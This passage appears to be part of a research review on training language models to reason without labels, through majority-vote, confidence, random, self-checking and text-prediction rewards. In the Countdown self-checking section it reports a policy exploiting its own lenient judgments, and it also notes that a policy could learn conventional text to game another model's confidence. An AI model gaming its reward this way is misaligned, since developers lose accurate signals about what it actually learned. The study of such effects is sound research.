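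Other results are harder to explain by sharpening alone. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. Answers to two problems outside the training data nevertheless went from wrong to right. They also trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on competition benchmarks still improved.

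Stability also depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally, and they recommend these rewards mainly for adapting a model to a small set of questions, as TTRL does.

They also measured how many steps each of seven models lasted under majority voting before fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on true answers, so the timing of the collapse can help predict that gain. Computing the rewards for this test takes no answer key, but checking when they go wrong does. The test therefore mainly saves computation, using less than a fifth of the tokens.

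### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of wrong votes can't be judged one question at a time, because each training step adds up the changes computed from many prompts and applies the total to weights that all the prompts share. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. Wrong votes therefore do serious damage only if their errors push the weights in the same direction.

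Suppose each prompt contributes a useful push of size 1 in a shared direction, plus an error of size 5 in its own direction. Over 256 prompts, the useful pushes add up to 256, while unrelated errors mostly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of prompts, to about 5 · 16 = 80. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 1,280, still five times the useful total.

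To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on the same rollouts. They measured the angle between the two by its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Any finite batch is noisy, and even two updates from true answers on different prompts had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. The researchers corrected for this with

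corrected cosine = X / √(Y · Z)

where X compares a majority-vote update with a true-answer update on different prompts, Y compares two true-answer updates, and Z compares two majority-vote updates. If all three are 0.6, votes agree with true answers as well as either agrees with itself, and the result is 1. On five Qwen and Llama models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

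This held even though many votes were wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

The most convincing test kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. The researchers reversed some of the true rewards, either at random or by a rule based on length. The rule withheld the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones.

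| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random | Corrected cosine, by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals shrink the update without changing its direction. At a 30% reversal rate, the update's expected size is 40% of the original, the same as with an answer checker that makes random mistakes at that rate. The length rule at the same rate shifts the update's direction slightly away from that of the true update.

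Rewards that favor a certain kind of text on every prompt also fell short of 1. A learned reward model reached 0.982, with a 95% interval of 0.974 to 0.991. The deviation is small, about 11 degrees, but a larger batch would not remove it. Self-certainty reached 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length. On the two Llama models, the corrected version reached only 0.76 to 0.79.

### From one update to a whole run

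Votes and true answers seem to push a policy in the same direction, yet only one of the two kinds of training collapses. The two results differ partly because Wilson and colleagues compared updates from the same policy, while He and colleagues followed a policy for hundreds of steps.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, and true answers worked better. On MATH-500, the average accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training with votes mostly made the policy give its existing majority answer more often, as expected from sharpening, while training with true answers more often changed which answer was in the majority.

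Sharpening still does not explain everything. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of them had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. These problems were not in the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

The updates matched at the start and at step 20. At step 10, the gradients were too noisy for a reliable estimate, although the errors still looked unrelated across prompts. Errors from different steps were slightly correlated, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and over the nine steps measured they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap between the two runs, so something other than noise in each update must be causing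 it. Twenty steps are too few to show what happens later, and by the end the vote-trained policy was already giving fewer answers that the program could parse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers one account of how a small shared error could take over. In a simplified model, every question has two possible answers, and the policy's log-odds for question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

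Here uᵢ applies only to that question, and v is a bias that all questions share, such as a preference for a certain number. The constant λ is how strongly the bias affects each question. With N questions, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, so the policy takes longer to settle on an answer to each question as N grows. Every question trains the shared bias, so the bias does not slow down. While questions remain undecided, a slight bias adds some votes for the answer it favors, those votes strengthen the bias, and eventually the policy may give the same answer to everything.

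In simulations with three samples per vote, collapse began at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² · log(0.096 / F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

and p is the initial probability of each question's preferred answer. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 370 questions if p is 0.6 and about 1,900 if p is 0.7. Above roughly 0.79, the model predicts no collapse at any size, because confident questions resist the bias. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small datasets are safe. It fits less well with a warning by Wilson and colleagues that returning to the same prompts could let errors build up, since the safest runs used the same 32 problems hundreds of times.

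Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the formula's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding varied answers across the batch stopped this bias, but the instability then moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

A real language model can fail in the same way. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. When it was trained to agree with itself, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. Nobody has yet tracked the shared error through a full-size run, from the early gains to the collapse, so it remains only a plausible explanation for collapse in those runs.

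### Random rewards

Some of the gains from majority voting may not come from the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of less and less useful rewards. One rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer, and another gave each response a 1 or a 0 at random, with equal probability. Before this training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

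| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| True answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority answer of the original model | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards raised scores by less than 6 points more than random rewards did. On Llama and OLMo models, random and incorrect rewards usually brought little improvement or made the model worse. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on other families. Zuo and colleagues, however, reported gains for Llama and Mistral, and differences in setup may explain the conflict.

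A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from the model and the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Under the useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%. If accuracy on each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have increased overall accuracy by only about 8 points, to 58%, so the model must have improved in other ways too.

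They suggest that the shift comes from GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops rewarding further change once the probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the limit restrains only its decreases. Under random rewards, this imbalance favors whatever the model already tends to write. Choshen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in translation.

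Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models get most answers right, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this second explanation and finds the effect of GRPO's limit too weak to explain the gains. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family.

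More recent experiments suggest that both explanations are incomplete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorized, and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Versions saved after the original training moved to more carefully chosen, task-focused text also made large gains with random rewards in some runs.

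Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the rollouts cannot explain the difference. They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The training seems to bring out an ability the model already has, provided the prompt indicates the task. But the effect is unreliable, and the most striking scores are the best of many runs.

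A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works. The reward should also beat a random one, preferably on several model families and on problems newer than the models.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting helped only a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, and only on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, when it had begun to converge on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

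Wrong labels were less harmful if some correct ones remained. The researchers replaced some of the correct labels with each model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did clearly worse once at least half the labels were wrong.

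Llama failed even though its answers were more diverse than Qwen's and it reached the maximum training reward faster. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning in Llama's correct math answers often did not support the final answer. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers instead of learning methods that work on new problems.

They then changed the starting model by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by about 43,500 problems with fully reasoned solutions. This model improved when majority voting supplied the reward. It did not improve when the same problems had come with final solutions but without the reasoning. So labels can be less necessary during reinforcement learning if the model has already learned enough from human writing and checked solutions.

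### Bringing in information from outside the policy

Taking votes from other models might reduce the effect of a policy's own errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewarded answers that matched the consensus of several different models. This gained 4.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 1.5 for the policy's own majority answer and 5.5 for true labels. In another experiment, the policy's own votes gained slightly more than the jury's, 9.0 points against 8.5. The voting models can still share mistakes, as a panel of LLM judges can. For questions that code can check, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool's verdict to the vote so that a popular wrong answer does not gain a larger share in every round.

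Ordinary text offers another source of information. A program can hide the next part of a document, let the policy predict it, and compare the prediction with what the writer actually wrote. Some of the methods that He and colleagues review reward a correct prediction of the next token. Another has the policy write out some reasoning first and rewards it according to how much the reasoning helps:

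reward = log P(next token | text and reasoning) − log P(next token | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Reasoning that lowers that probability gets a negative reward. Confidence alone is not rewarded here, because the prediction is scored against the token that actually comes next in the text.

A reward for predicting single tokens can miss good continuations that use different words. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) has the policy write several tokens, mostly at points where it is uncertain, and compares the policy's internal representations of that continuation with those of the real one. A continuation can then get partial credit without matching word for word. Other methods reconstruct the original text from the policy's output, as dual learning did for translation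 in 2016.

These rewards can draw on an enormous supply of text that needs no labeling. But they teach a policy to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes, rather than to write what a user would find helpful. He et al. consider them more promising for scaling up than rewards based on confidence or voting, but did not test them.

The researchers tested self-checking, which relies on some problems being much easier to check than to solve. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that 3 · 7 + 5 works. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model judged whether its own solutions were right, and those judgments were the reward.

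Self-checking led to much higher accuracy than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit its own lenient judgments and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy recovered and more than half stayed correct. The model with instruction training learned with both checking prompts and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, while the version without it learned with only one of the prompts.

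Countdown is a favorable case for using a model's own judgment as the reward, because checking a sum is much easier than checking an essay or a medical recommendation. There is also no practical need for the model's judgment here, since a few lines of code could check the answers perfectly. When a program can check answers, as with formal proofs or numerical tests of an integral, developers can do without an answer key and still have a reward that does not depend on the policy's own judgment.

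### Beyond questions with one answer

Voting requires a way to tell when two outputs give the same answer. This is easy for numbers and letters, but two correct programs may look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* therefore says that future work would need a measure of code equivalence before voting could be used for code. For short factual answers, one method groups rollouts by meaning and rewards each with its group's share of all rollouts, so an answer in a group of five out of eight gets 0.625.

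Longer texts don't fall naturally into groups of matching answers. One summary can be accurate but badly organized, and another well organized but inaccurate. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that majority voting extends to open-ended tasks or checklists, where a response can meet some requirements and miss others. Even if a program could find the most typical of eight poems, there would be little reason to think it was the best.

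Confidence rewards do not need a final answer, so a developer could apply them to any text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a second model's confidence to train a policy on open-ended instructions. The reward is the average log-probability that the second model assigns to the policy's response. The policy cannot raise this reward just by becoming more confident in its own responses. But it could still learn to write repetitive or conventional text, because the second model also assigns high probability to such text.

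*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as creative writing into a game. A program secretly makes one player the spy. Players get a higher reward for a text when fewer other players suspect them, and they also get a reward for identifying the spy. Because the program has a record of who the spy is, it can compute every reward without a label or a judge. Whether the game improves writing depends on how closely the skills needed to win match the qualities readers care about, and testing that still requires readers.
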